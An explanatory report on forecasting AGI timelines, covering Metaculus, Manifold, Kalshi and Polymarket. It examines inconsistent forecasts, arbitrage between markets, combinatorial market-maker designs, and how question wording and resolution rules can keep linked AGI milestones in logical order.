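One person can't do much to correct the published Metaculus forecast either. The weak AGI question has about 1,800 forecasters, and the newest forecast gets roughly 1.2% of the weight. If the crowd gives a 50% chance by some date and a newcomer gives 20%, the community prediction falls to about 49.6%. On the gap question, which has fewer forecasters, the newest forecast gets nearly 3%. Correcting a Metaculus forecast takes dozens of people, while a trader with enough money can correct a market price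 alone.

In a forum argument from around 2022, one participant cited predictable movements in Metaculus's AGI forecasts as a sign that the community was doing badly. A forecaster who defended the site agreed that it was full of contradictions. At the time, the AGI forecast gave a 4% chance that AGI already existed, and another question had 14% of its probability on an upper limit at which its own rules said it could not resolve. The defender said that regular users knew about such problems and could fix most of them easily, but that nearly all of these users were unpaid volunteers.

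As evidence, the defender said that only 601 people had more than 1,000 points on the site, and that someone could reach 1,000 points by forecasting on just six questions, which took less than an hour. Those few hundred people had thousands of questions to keep up to date, each with a long text to read, and the most active tended to burn out. They focused on tournaments with prizes and topics in the news. The defender concluded that anyone who wanted to show they were better than the crowd should win a tournament, since pointing out contradictions proved very little.

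The argument explains well why a contradiction can last for years after people first notice it, but it is less convincing about how easy contradictions are to fix. A user can fix their own forecasts in minutes, but not the community's. Many conflicts between AGI questions also come from differences in definitions or in who answers, which more effort from the same volunteers wouldn't remove.

### Real money on an OpenAI announcement

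The main real-money contracts on AGI are bets on whether OpenAI will announce it. In February 2025, Polymarket gave a 27% chance of an announcement that year and Kalshi gave 24%. The Information reported that by late 2025, the two platforms priced an announcement in 2026 at between 11% and 15%. The most recent prices, from spring 2026, are on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page for trading Kalshi's contracts.

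| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi price, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% |
| Before 2028 | 26% |
| Before 2030 | 44% |

These three prices are in a logically possible order, and the first is close to the 14% that Manifold's traders, who bet play money, gave in May 2026.

None of them limits the probability that AGI arrives. Besides announcing AGI prematurely, OpenAI could build a qualifying system and avoid the term, or another company could get there first. Any pair of probabilities for the two events is therefore coherent. To connect them, a trader needs a third forecast, the chance that an announcement would be true:

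P(AGI by t) ≥ P(announcement by t) × P(AGI by t, if there is an announcement by t).

A trader who accepted Kalshi's 44% and thought half of such announcements would be true should give AGI at least a 22% chance before 2030.

A contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI is partly a forecast of the company's business decisions, and its reasons for making an announcement have also changed. Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would reportedly have lost access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, which the two companies had defined as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that this agreement had ended by late April 2026. *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (新智元, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, argues that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, needs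 to deliver AGI before the company's planned stock market listing in 2027, and reports that he gave the end of 2026 as the date.

It is also unclear what would count as an announcement. In August 2026, according to 新智元, Nvidia's chief executive said on an earnings call that AGI had already been achieved for many tasks, and that the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is. Nvidia had just reported a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Within hours, the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, objected that the score was for the public demonstration games, not the benchmark itself. The chief executive's remark can't settle a contract about OpenAI, but similar words from Altman would cause a dispute. Greg Brockman's statement in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI might also cause one.

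Kalshi and Polymarket might rule differently on such a statement. Kalshi's rule requires OpenAI to announce that it has attained AGI, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". Polymarket's rule, which appears on Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027*, also accepts an announcement by an official representative and allows the use of a consensus of credible reporting. If someone disputes a proposed outcome on Polymarket, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote on it. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) warn that large holders can influence these votes. They also describe a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship that could pay out on only one winner, although the organisers had declared two.

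In February 2025, a trader could buy a YES share on Kalshi and a NO share on Polymarket for 97 cents together, and make 3 cents if both platforms resolved the question the same way. If the rules were the same then as in 2026, this was the riskier combination, because an informal remark that satisfied Polymarket but not Kalshi would have made both shares worthless. The potential 3-cent profit may have been fair compensation for that risk.

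The sums at stake are also small. Around June 2026, Struct showed 504 traders on Polymarket's AGI contract, with $78,000 in volume and $9,139 in liquidity. Even a trader who could put all of that liquidity into a trade with a 4% return would make less than $400. Fees were hardly an obstacle, at $71 in total. The same page listed a market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of that month, with a volume of $1.82 million, 23 times that of the AGI contract.

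Traders like betting on AI, but they prefer bets that end soon. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model came to almost $10 million in one week of late 2025. It also reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. An OpenAI employee might know about an AGI announcement days in advance, so other traders have a reason not to leave large offers open on that contract.

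### How traders profit from inconsistency on Polymarket

Traders do try to profit from inconsistent prices when a market is large and its outcomes are clearly linked. Saguillo and colleagues studied 17,218 yes/no outcomes and 86 million bids from Polymarket markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. They looked for arbitrage between YES and NO on the same outcome, among the competing outcomes of one market, and between two separate markets.

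Separate markets are the hardest to keep consistent, because someone first has to work out which ones depend on each other. Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets on the same topic with the same end date. They gave each pair to a language model, which listed every combination of outcomes that could come true together. A market with three outcomes and another with four have twelve combinations. The markets are dependent if any of the twelve is impossible, and independent otherwise. To keep the lists short, the researchers reduced large markets to the four most traded outcomes and a fifth that combined the rest.

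For arbitrage, their definition required dependence so strong that a set of outcomes in one market came true exactly when a set in the other did. For example, neither "the Democrat wins" nor "the Democrat wins by some margin" can be true without the other.

The model checked 46,360 pairs of election markets and labelled 1,576 of them dependent. An automatic test against the definition left 374, and when the researchers read those, they found only 13 genuine. Most of the others had a looser connection, such as one market on a swing state and another on the whole election, or the model had confused the popular vote with the electoral college. Eight markets, mostly with ambiguous wording, contributed to 1,469 invalid results. None of the 2,267 pairs outside the main election group met the definition.

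The profits were just as unequal.

| Where traders found the arbitrage | Profit |
|---|---|
| YES and NO on one outcome | $10.6 million |
| Competing outcomes in one market | $29.0 million |
| Two separate markets | about $95,000 |

Traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices, but only a quarter of one percent of it came from comparing separate markets. The most successful account made just over $2 million from 4,049 transactions, around $500 each, in a pattern that looked automated. There were many opportunities between separate markets. One pair, on who would win the popular vote and whether that person would become president, had 6,630 opportunities, but traders made only $18,472 from them. Across the linked pairs, the largest possible profit from an opportunity averaged about $100, because most opportunities appeared when little money was on offer.

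Yearly AGI markets would not have shown up in this search, because they have different end dates and the dependence runs only from the earlier deadline to the later one. Saguillo and colleagues leave such weaker links for later research, giving the example of a team that has to win the semifinal before it can win the final. They also set a minimum profit of 5 cents on the dollar, because a trader's orders fill separately and one may fail. The invented 4-cent trade would have fallen below that minimum.

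The findings still give reason to expect traders to correct AGI markets slowly. Traders left profitable inconsistencies between separate markets even during an election that attracted billions of dollars and had a known date. AGI markets have a tiny fraction of that money, deadlines up to decades away and definitions that people dispute. Finding linked markets probably takes much less work now, since the study used a small open model from early 2025 and current models read rules far more reliably. Easier searching should help most with contracts that end within months, such as those on an announcement before 2027. A trader who instantly found a reversal between two markets on AGI in the 2040s would still have to wait some fifteen years for the guaranteed payout, or hope that someone else corrected the prices first.

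## Which platform features keep forecasts in logical order?

Several platforms have features that stop users from entering inconsistent forecasts, but each feature covers only a single question or market. None links the weak AGI, general AI and gap questions, so Metaculus's software would accept forecasts that made general AI more likely than weak AGI to arrive by any given date.

| Feature | What the platform enforces | What it leaves to users |
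|---|---|---|
| Metaculus date question | A later deadline never gets a lower probability | Agreement with other questions |
| Metaculus multiple choice | Options add up to 100% | Agreement with other questions |
| Metaculus question group | Nothing | Order and totals, shown on one page |
| Metaculus conditional pair | Nothing | Agreement with the unconditional forecasts |
| Metaculus question link | Nothing | Everything, with a note that two questions are related |
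| Manifold linked answers | Prices add up to 100% | Agreement with other markets |
| Polymarket negative risk | A fixed exchange rate between shares | The prices |
| Kalshi collateral return | Early repayment of guaranteed winnings | The prices |

### Dates and multiple choice

On a Metaculus date question, each forecast is a single probability distribution over dates, so a later deadline never gets a lower probability than an earlier one. Combining forecasts preserves this order. The one-point reversals on RemNi's yearly ladder therefore could not happen within the general AI question. Readers can also use that one forecast to find the probability of general AI by each of several years.

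In a Metaculus multiple-choice question, the options must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and each forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100%. Metaculus gives the example "Which AI world will come to pass before 2050?", where the options are scenarios for how advanced AI might first arrive and the question resolves to the one that happens first. Metaculus can add or remove options while a question is open, so an option's probability may change just because the list of options did.

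Making a question's options add up to 100% can make them disagree with forecasts on other pages. In the earlier example of three laboratories competing to build AGI, the median forecast was 10% for each. A multiple-choice question that combined forecasts by taking medians would have to scale these up to 33% each, while a separate yes/no question about one of the laboratories would still show 10%.

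A multiple-choice question with the options "general AI first", "superintelligence first" and "neither before 2100" would measure the probability forecasters give to the unexpected order, in which superintelligence comes first. The AGI date questions don't measure this probability, which limits how far the superintelligence curve can coherently rise above the general AI curve.

### Question groups

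A Metaculus question group puts related questions on one page. The platform's rules don't guarantee consistent forecasts, although Metaculus tells users that they can forecast there "confident that they are keeping all of their predictions internally consistent". Users can skip questions in a group, and they can still give a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one.

Metaculus recommends question groups for series such as "Will X happen by 2025? By 2026? By 2027?", in which the probability cannot logically fall from one year to the next. A group makes a reversal easy to see. But users may skip questions, so each year can have a different set of forecasters, which can put the community predictions out of order. A single question asking for the date avoids both the differences in forecasters and the reversals.

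Groups would be more useful for the weak and general AI questions, which a single date question can't replace. Metaculus can convert existing questions into a group and move their comments to the new page. Forecasters would then see both dates whenever they updated one, and reaffirming would renew both forecasts at once. This should reduce outdated forecasts, but forecasters could still enter the dates in the wrong order.

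### Conditional pairs

*Metaculus Introduces New Conditional Pair Forecast Questions* describes conditional pairs as a way to make implicit differences explicit so that people can discuss and score them. In one pair on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, the first event (the parent) is human-machine intelligence parity by 2040, and the second (the child) is US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050. When the parent resolves, Metaculus cancels the forecast for the case that didn't happen and later scores the other one.

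According to Metaculus's current FAQ, both questions in a conditional pair must be yes/no questions, which excludes questions about the date of AGI. *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions to Explore Relationships Between Events* (christian, 2023) announced a wider version, in which the child question could ask for a date or a number. Its example was when humans will reach Mars, depending on whether SpaceX's Starship reached orbit that year. Metaculus may have dropped this version when it later rewrote its entire site, as reported in *The State of Metaculus* (2025), or the FAQ may leave it out.

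The wider version would measure how strongly the wait for weak AGI and the gap after it are correlated, which is the number most needed to judge the superintelligence dates. Metaculus could ask for the gap twice, once assuming weak AGI arrives before September 2027 (the July 2026 median) and once assuming it arrives later. The next table shows what forecasters should answer at different correlations, using the same lognormal fit to the July 2026 forecasts.

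| Correlation between the two waits | Median gap if weak AGI comes early | Median gap if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 months | 28 months |
| 0.5 | 13 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 10 months | 80 months |

At a correlation of about 0.7, superintelligence and general AI have the same median date. So if forecasters expected the gap for a late AGI to be more than about eight times as long as for an early one, their July forecasts would put superintelligence before general AI.

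Pooling conditional forecasts can also break the law of total probability. Suppose two forecasters both think general AI can't arrive before 2030 unless weak AGI has arrived before 2028.

| | Weak AGI before 2028 | General AI before 2030, if so | General AI before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 37% |

Each person's first two numbers multiply to give the third, but the averages of the first two multiply to 25%, while the average of the third is 37%. The optimist's high conditional forecast should count for more than it does in an equally weighted pool, because the optimist also thinks the condition is much more likely to be met. A conditional pair can therefore look inconsistent with its two original questions even when nobody has made a mistake.

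### Question links

Question links are the only Metaculus feature designed to connect any two questions across the site. Metaculus launched them as an experimental feature on 8 August 2025, according to its *News*. A user specifies which question affects the other, whether the effect is positive or negative, and roughly how strong it is. Links work with every question type except multiple choice, so users can link the two AGI date questions, the gap question and the oracle question.

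A link describes a causal influence, but keeping AGI forecasts in order requires logical limits. A strong positive link from weak AGI to general AI means that news bringing the first closer should bring the second closer too. The link would have drawn attention to the winter of 2025–26, when the two medians moved in opposite directions, which was unusual but logically consistent. Two forecasts in the wrong order could satisfy the link for years as long as they moved up and down together. Links also join questions in pairs, while the equation for superintelligence involves a date, a gap and a second date.

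*Predictions as Public Works Project*, an earlier description of Metaculus's plans, considers asking forecasters directly for the causal effect of one event on another. Such questions could not resolve, as it acknowledges, because no later event can by itself prove a causal link right or wrong. But it saw an advantage in asking them, which is that they avoid a confusion in conditional forecasts. The forecast for one event can differ depending on whether another happens merely because a third factor, such as faster chips, affects both.

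In February 2026, Metaculus found a way to score links indirectly. Hickman (2026), in *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool*, invited everyone in that season's Metaculus Cup to link its questions to one another or to questions outside it. From 6 February, each participant with at least one link got a forecasting bot. The bots had the same basic design but used different links:

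1. The bot forecast every day on the Cup questions and on any questions linked to them.
2. When its forecast on one question changed, it took that change into account on the questions further along the chain.
3. Metaculus compared its total peer score at the end of the Cup with that of a baseline bot that used no links.

The prize pool was $5,000, and participants could add or change links throughout. On questions without links, a participant's bot was supposed to match the baseline exactly, so any difference in score would come from the links. Hickman still expected the results to be noisy.

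Metaculus has apparently not published a result on the effect of links. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's studies of bots up to May 2026, attributes better scores mainly to newer models, better software around the model, wider research and statistical adjustment of the forecasts. None of its main conclusions concerns links. In the Fall 2025 bot tournament, the software around the model added 5 to 11 points per question for the top five bots, which provides a comparison for any effect of links.

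It is also unclear whether anyone linked the AGI questions, but the contest gave participants little reason to. According to *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live*, each Cup lasts four months and covers current events. Linking the weak AGI and general AI questions could improve a bot's score only if one of them was also linked to a Cup question, such as whether a company would release a model by April. Even then, the bot would earn points only for its forecast about the release, not for putting the AGI dates in the right order.

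Another experimental Metaculus feature, the index, combines forecasts on several questions into one number without requiring them to be consistent. Each question has a weight and a direction. *The State of Metaculus* describes the first index, which measures how ready the world is for AGI. If forecasts on two of its questions contradicted each other, the index would average them without revealing the contradiction.

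### Linked answers on the markets

On Manifold, the creator of a market with several answers can link them so that their prices always add up to 100%. When a trader buys YES on one answer, the software adjusts the others in the same transaction. The adjustment relies on an equivalence between YES and NO shares. If a market has n answers and exactly one will win, holding one NO share on every answer except one pays n − 2 for certain, plus 1 if the remaining answer wins. Buying those NO shares is therefore the same as buying one YES share on the remaining answer and setting aside n − 2 in cash.

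If each answer is a year, the price of AGI before 2031 is the sum of the prices for all earlier years, so it can't be lower than the price of AGI before 2030. Manifold's date markets work the same way with periods of time. Prices in RemNi's ladder can fall out of order because each deadline is a separate market. The fast take-off market also can't have had linked answers, since its two prices added up to 118% in March 2025.

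Polymarket handles exclusive outcomes with a mechanism it calls negative risk, which lets a trader convert a NO share on one outcome into a YES share on each of the others. The conversion is fair because exactly one outcome will win. Polymarket can't simply rescale the prices, because traders set them through their own offers. Suppose three companies are priced at 50%, 40% and 20% in a market on which will have the best AI model. A trader can buy NO on the first company for 50 cents, convert it into YES shares on the other two, and sell those for 60 cents. The trader makes 10 cents without waiting for the market to resolve.

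Conversion makes a total above 100% cheap to correct, but a trader still has to make the trade. Saguillo and colleagues found large profits from this kind of arbitrage, which suggests that prices were often inconsistent. Profiting from a total below 100% takes longer, because a trader who buys YES on every outcome has to hold the full set until one pays out.

Kalshi groups related contracts into events and marks the events in which only one contract can win. A trader who holds NO on two such contracts is certain to be paid $1 for at least one of them, so Kalshi returns that dollar early. If the YES prices are 60 and 55 cents, the two NO positions cost 85 cents together. The trader gets $1 back immediately and another $1 later if neither contract wins.

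The same reasoning applies to deadlines, where it would matter more. The main drawback of correcting a reversal between two AGI deadlines is the wait for the guaranteed dollar. If an exchange released that dollar on the day of the trade, even a one-point reversal between two markets on AGI in the 2040s would be worth correcting, provided fees were low. The exchange could safely release it early only if both contracts were certain to use the same ruling on AGI.

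None of these mechanisms connects different events. Kalshi's contracts on an OpenAI announcement would trade separately from a contract on superintelligence, and any two Manifold markets on different AGI milestones would also trade separately.

### One market for every combination

A combinatorial market would connect the forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the standard design in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), in which one automated market maker sets a price for every possible combination of outcomes, usually called a state. The price of any single event is the sum of the prices of the states in which it happens. All prices come from one probability distribution, so they are consistent by definition.

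The market maker follows a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. Let q(s) be the number of $1 shares that traders hold on state s, and let b be a number that the sponsor chooses. The price of state s is

p(s) = e^(q(s)/b) ÷ the sum of e^(q/b) over all states.

With a larger b, traders must spend more to move prices. When a trader raises the price of an event from p to p′, the formula multiplies the price of every state in which the event happens by p′ ÷ p, and the price of every other state by (1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p).

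For example, three AGI milestones with a 2030 deadline have four possible states if we assume, for simplicity, that they can only arrive in the usual order.

| What has arrived before 2030 | Price at first | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 27.3% |
| Weak AGI only | 30% | 20.5% |
| Weak AGI and general AI | 18% | 12.3% |
| All three, including superintelligence | 12% | 40% |

Weak AGI starts at 60%, general AI at 30% and superintelligence at 12%. With b at $100, a trader then spends $38.30 on about 159 shares of superintelligence, which raises its price to 40%. In separate markets, superintelligence would now be ten points more likely than general AI, and someone would have to find the contradiction and tie up money to remove it. The combined market avoids this by raising general AI to 52% and weak AGI to 73% in the same transaction.

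The trader might not want those side effects if they have no new view on when general AI will arrive and only expect superintelligence to follow it faster. They can then make a conditional bet, which stands only if general AI arrives before 2030 and is refunded otherwise. The probability of superintelligence given general AI starts at 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. Raising it to 60% moves superintelligence from 12% to 18% and leaves weak AGI at 60% and general AI at 30%. Hanson later showed that the logarithmic rule is special in keeping the probability of the condition fixed in this way.

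A full version of the market would have an outcome for each combination of years. If each milestone can arrive in any year from 2027 to 2040, or "later or never", it has 15 possibilities, so three milestones have 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 combinations. The market would show how all three dates are related, so readers could look up the median date of superintelligence directly, without adding a gap to another median, and see whether traders expect an early AGI to be followed by a short gap.

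If all states start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln(number of states). With b at $100, that is $812 for 3,375 states. The sponsor could also lose up to $812 in total on three separate markets with 15 outcomes each, because the logarithm of 15³ is three times the logarithm of 15. Combining the three milestones in one market therefore keeps their forecasts consistent without increasing the sponsor's largest possible loss.

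### The cost of calculating prices

The calculation gets harder as the market adds questions, because every new question multiplies the number of states.

| Market | States |
|---|---|
| Three milestones, by year to 2040 | 3,375 |
| Three milestones, by month to 2060 | about 68 million |
| Three milestones and the eight component tests, by year to 2040 | about 8.6 trillion |

An ordinary computer can handle the first market instantly and the second more slowly. The third adds the four parts of each AGI test, and the direct method can't handle it, even without growth, employment or extinction.

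Limiting what traders may bet on does not always make exact prices easy to calculate. In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), Yiling Chen and colleagues studied three simple kinds of bet. Two can be illustrated with a horse race: a bet that a horse finishes in one of several chosen positions, and a bet that one horse beats another. The third is a bet on a combination of two yes/no events. They proved that calculating exact prices under Hanson's rule is #P-hard for all three, which means at least as hard as counting every solution to a large logical puzzle. Nobody knows a fast method for that, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

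A bet that weak AGI will come before general AI has the same form as a bet that one horse will beat another. The hardness result describes how the difficulty grows with the number of horses, but three milestones can occur in only six orders, apart from ties, so the result is not an obstacle for a small AGI market.

Miroslav Dudík, Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock proposed a compromise for larger markets in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (2012). Their market maker prices small groups of outcomes separately and searches for violations of known rules, such as the rule that a contract on general AI before 2030 can't cost more than one on weak AGI before 2030. When it finds a violation, it makes the arbitrage trade itself. These trades can't lose money, so they don't increase the sponsor's worst possible loss.

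The compromise passes on less information than Hanson's design. In the earlier example, raising superintelligence from 12% to 25% would leave general AI at 30%, because that breaks no rule. Raising it to 40% would break the rule, and the market maker would buy general AI and sell superintelligence until the prices met at about 35%, if both markets had the same b. Hanson's market maker would move general AI in both cases.

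Dudík and colleagues tested their method on survey forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election, then ran a public market on the 2012 elections in which people could construct millions of predictions. In 2016, Christian Kroer, Dudík and others removed arbitrage from bets on a 63-game college basketball tournament with 2^63, or about nine quintillion, possible results (*Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*). An AGI market with a few dozen linked questions would be well within that size, although basketball brackets have a much tidier structure than forecasts about technology.

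### SciCast

SciCast instead used a network of direct relationships between questions. George Mason University ran this public forecasting market on science and technology with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and Hanson was one of its researchers. A forecaster could change the probability of one event while assuming a particular answer to another question, and the market automatically updated the related forecasts.

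SciCast stored its probabilities in a Bayesian network, which records how each question depends on a few others instead of listing every combination of outcomes. The AGI milestones could form a chain from weak AGI to general AI to superintelligence. With 15 outcomes each, the chain would need 15 + 225 + 225 = 465 probabilities instead of 3,375. A chain of all three milestones and the eight component tests would need 2,265 instead of 8.6 trillion.

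Leaving relationships out of the network saves computation. The three-milestone chain assumes that once the date of general AI is known, the date of weak AGI adds no information about superintelligence. That may be wrong, since a short interval between weak AGI and general AI could be a sign of fast progress. The market can restore the missing connection, but the calculation slows down as the network becomes denser. So somebody has to decide which relationships matter, much as participants in the Metaculus links contest did. SciCast used its network to set the published probabilities, while Metaculus gave the links only to bots.

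SciCast showed that a public combinatorial market could run on real questions, but it depended on research funding that ended in 2015. It also required more of its users than an ordinary market, because someone may have an opinion on the date of AGI but not on how that date should change if a robot assembles a model car in 2028.

Starting prices would be harder to choose in an AGI version. The sponsor might set a price of zero for every state in which superintelligence comes before general AI, but under Hanson's formula a price of zero can never rise, whatever traders learn. If the wording then allowed superintelligence to resolve first, the price of the actual outcome would be stuck at zero. A small positive price avoids this, but the sponsor would lose more if the unlikely state came true. With b at $100, the sponsor could lose up to $921 on a state that started at 0.01%.

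## What can question writers and moderators do?

Question writers and moderators can keep linked AGI questions from resolving in contradictory ways, but they can't make the forecasts agree. Neither Metaculus nor Manifold appears to authorize or require anyone to adjust one forecast to fit another. Staff and question creators control the wording and resolution, but rewording a question that has been open for years changes what the earlier forecasts meant, even if the new wording is sensible.

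### Who can change a question

On Metaculus, any user can propose a question, and moderators choose which proposals to publish. Fewer people can edit a question as it gets closer to opening.

| Who | When they can edit |
|---|---|
| Author | While the question is a draft or awaiting review |
| Moderators | From review until forecasting begins |
| Administrators | At any time, but they avoid changing resolution terms once forecasting has begun |

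On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. Metaculus came closest to adjusting forecasts with the Metaculus Prediction, a second forecast that calibrated users and gave them different weights, which it retired in November 2024. This forecast adjusted for differences between forecasters but didn't correct conflicts between questions.

Reviewers can fix a question most easily before it opens. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives an AI agent a checklist for reviewing proposed questions. One item is whether the source that decides the outcome has a 99% probability of still existing at resolution. To meet that standard over ten years, a source can have at most a 0.1% chance of disappearing each year. The weak AGI question could run for 180 years, which lowers the limit to about 0.006%, too low for any annual contest to meet.

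Manifold started from the opposite principle. Its founders, James, Stephen and Austin, presented it as a site where a market's creator decides how it resolves. According to an early Manifold FAQ, "nothing" happens when a creator resolves a market wrongly. The rules are now stricter, and Manifold can cancel markets or overrule resolutions that break its community guidelines. Moderators can also resolve some markets for inactive creators if the outcome is obvious. Manifold counts a creator as active if they have bet, commented or opened a market in the past two weeks.

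Real-money platforms also revise their rules. According to Polymarket's *how are markets clarified*, the company can add a note headed "Additional context" after trading has begun if something happens that was not foreseen in the original rules.

### When a market's creator leaves

The dispute over RemNi's yearly markets shows how hard it is to repair a definition after people have bet on it. RemNi deleted their account, which left about 25 AGI markets and nine superintelligence markets without their original judge. The user dreev, acting as a moderator, suggested tying the AGI markets to Manifold's most popular AGI market, which is about a high-quality Turing test.

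Traders on Manifold objected that the Turing test could not settle the superintelligence markets and that it left out RemNi's requirement that AGI "learn quickly, and learn from experience". One trader expected the test to resolve a year or two late because the big laboratories try to stop their models from deceiving people. Manifold still described the proposed replacement's criteria as a draft, and the only test that traders there expected was one in 2029 for the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor.

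Manifold could instead have cancelled the markets and refunded everyone, but one trader thought that taking back profits years later would make the site worse. Another wanted moderators without a stake to help decide, and wanted traders in every linked market to be told. They had reason to worry, because dreev had disclosed betting heavily on NO and other people were already trading on guesses about which definition would win.

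A moderator eventually made the baseline a remote-worker standard that dreev had suggested in spring 2025. A trader had objected that an AI might do a remote job without learning quickly. The choice takes account of this objection because only a NO on that standard settles a ladder market, so doing remote work became necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

Any clarification can also move money between traders, even when a moderator improves an AGI market's wording to match another market. In the discussion of *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one trader describes asking creators what their rules mean, then betting on the answers when a notification arrives.

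### The tests in the weak AGI question

The Loebner Prize no longer exists, but *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the format of its 2018 finals. In each of four rounds, four judges questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges.

The weak AGI question requires a system to pass such a test "reliably", without saying how often. Suppose a program imitates people so well that each of the four judges can only guess. It would fool at least two of them 69% of the time (11 times out of 16), but would do so three times in a row only about 32% of the time. Requiring three straight passes would therefore usually reject a perfect imitation, so someone needs to decide what "reliably" means before a real candidate appears.

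When a resolution source disappears, Metaculus administrators normally look for a functional equivalent, but they may annul the question instead. They did not substitute another contest when the Loebner medal question closed in March 2025. The weak AGI question, however, requires only a test of the same type, so a new contest with the old format should qualify.

The question can be resolved without a contest. Its March 2023 text, in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), also allows a "confident credible statement" from developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. A developer could therefore state that its training data stayed within the limit of ten SAT exams without publishing the data. The main obstacle is that a company gains little by certifying that its model could pass as human and was trained on hardly any SAT papers.

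If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The general AI question has a similar panel. According to the criteria copied on Manifold's mirror of the Metaculus question, the panel's judgement is one of three separate routes to resolution, so the panel can act without a dispute. Metaculus administrators also judge whether the two-hour Turing test was well designed.

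Both panels resemble a Metaculus Resolution Council, though neither is called one. A council is one or more named people who resolve a question that could be among the most important 1% on the site. The difference could matter because Metaculus can replace an unavailable council member, while the weak AGI question has no stated successor for its author, who might have to choose experts as late as 2199. Using one council for both questions would also prevent two panels from reaching opposite conclusions about the same system.

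### How resolutions can break the order

Suppose a system passes the general AI test in 2029 but was trained on hundreds of SAT exams. The general AI question would resolve, but the weak AGI question, read strictly, would stay open. Forecasters who expected weak AGI first would lose points because of a training-data rule, even though AI had developed much as they expected.

A late ruling doesn't necessarily put the recorded dates in the wrong order. The weak AGI question resolves to the first date on which the qualifying system and its capabilities were public, so a panel could rule in 2031 that a system from 2027 had passed. However, backdating can't help if every capable system was trained on too many exams to qualify.

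This would also affect questions that count from weak AGI. If the world agreed in 2032 that superintelligence existed, but the weak AGI question was still unresolved, the question about the gap between them would have no starting date. If weak AGI resolved later, the gap would be negative, which the scale does not allow. Metaculus annuls questions when events overturn a key assumption, and forecasters then receive no score. The Metaculus question on the number of years from the silver Turing test to AGI has the same weakness, because it needs a date for a test that may never take place.

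### Letting one milestone settle another

Metaculus could prevent these reversals by adding a clause to the weak AGI question that resolves it to the same date as the general AI question if general AI resolves first. The March 2023 text has no such clause.

The clause would change the forecast very little. Under the new rule, weak AGI arrives when either test is passed, so

new P(weak AGI by t) = P(weak AGI by t) + P(general AI by t, but not weak AGI).

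The last term can't exceed the probability that general AI comes first, so a forecaster who puts that at 5% should raise their weak AGI curve by at most five percentage points on any date. A second clause could let superintelligence settle both AGI questions, so the gap couldn't be negative. But a mistaken ruling on the stronger milestone would also settle the weaker ones.

Existing markets use related clauses. In the Hendrycks market on Manifold, one qualifying release settles every later year as YES, so the yearly answers can't contradict one another. The fast take-off market on Manifold covers the case in which the first AGI is also superintelligent. According to Manifold, the market on whether the general AI question is too weak can't resolve until Metaculus resolves that question, and another market depends on users' polls. Metaculus automatically annuls one half of a conditional pair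 when the parent question resolves. None of these clauses uses a stronger AGI milestone to settle a separate question about a weaker one, but they show that platforms can implement such a rule.

Linked questions can resolve differently if one copies the other's criteria instead of following its result. Manifold's mirror of the general AI question kept the old MMLU rule after Metaculus relaxed it. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject could therefore meet Metaculus's criteria but not the mirror's. Following Metaculus's result would avoid that, but the mirror would then inherit any mistake or annulment.

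Manifold creators can also resolve an unclear outcome to a percentage. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this over cancelling the market, for example by treating an ambiguous event as 75% YES. When markets ask the same question with yearly deadlines, a later deadline must not resolve to a lower percentage than an earlier one. If "AGI before 2028" resolved at 75% and "AGI before 2029" at 60%, a trader with one NO share in the first and one YES share in the second would receive 25 + 60 = 85 cents, although the pair should pay at least a dollar.

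### The cost of changing the terms

A shared definition would remove many conflicts, but people often change a definition when they adopt it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the source of the Hendrycks score, reserves the term AGI for a score of 100%, while Manifold's market accepts anything above 95%. The score also leaves out physical skills. If Metaculus used it for its general AI question, the model Ferrari task would disappear, and forecasters who had chosen late dates because of robotics would be answering a different question.

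Metaculus has already made changes of this kind. An early version of the weak AGI question called a system that passed the four tests "an artificial general intelligence". By March 2023, Metaculus had changed the label to "AI system" without changing the tests. Relaxing the MMLU condition, by contrast, changed the event being forecast, as would most of the obvious repairs to the weak AGI question.

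| Change to the weak AGI question | Effect on a consistent forecast |
|---|---|
| Write out the old Loebner format | Little, unless "reliably" becomes much stricter |
| Require Metaculus's long adversarial Turing test | Later dates |
| Replace the SAT limit with a new, unseen exam | Earlier dates |
| Let general AI settle weak AGI | Slightly earlier dates |

The second change would have created a contradiction in October 2025. Forecasters then gave weak AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 17 October 2027, but gave the long Turing test only about a 34% chance of being passed by that date (drawing a straight line between its quartiles). They would have had to lower their forecast for weak AGI by that date from 50% to about 34% or less, without any news about AI.

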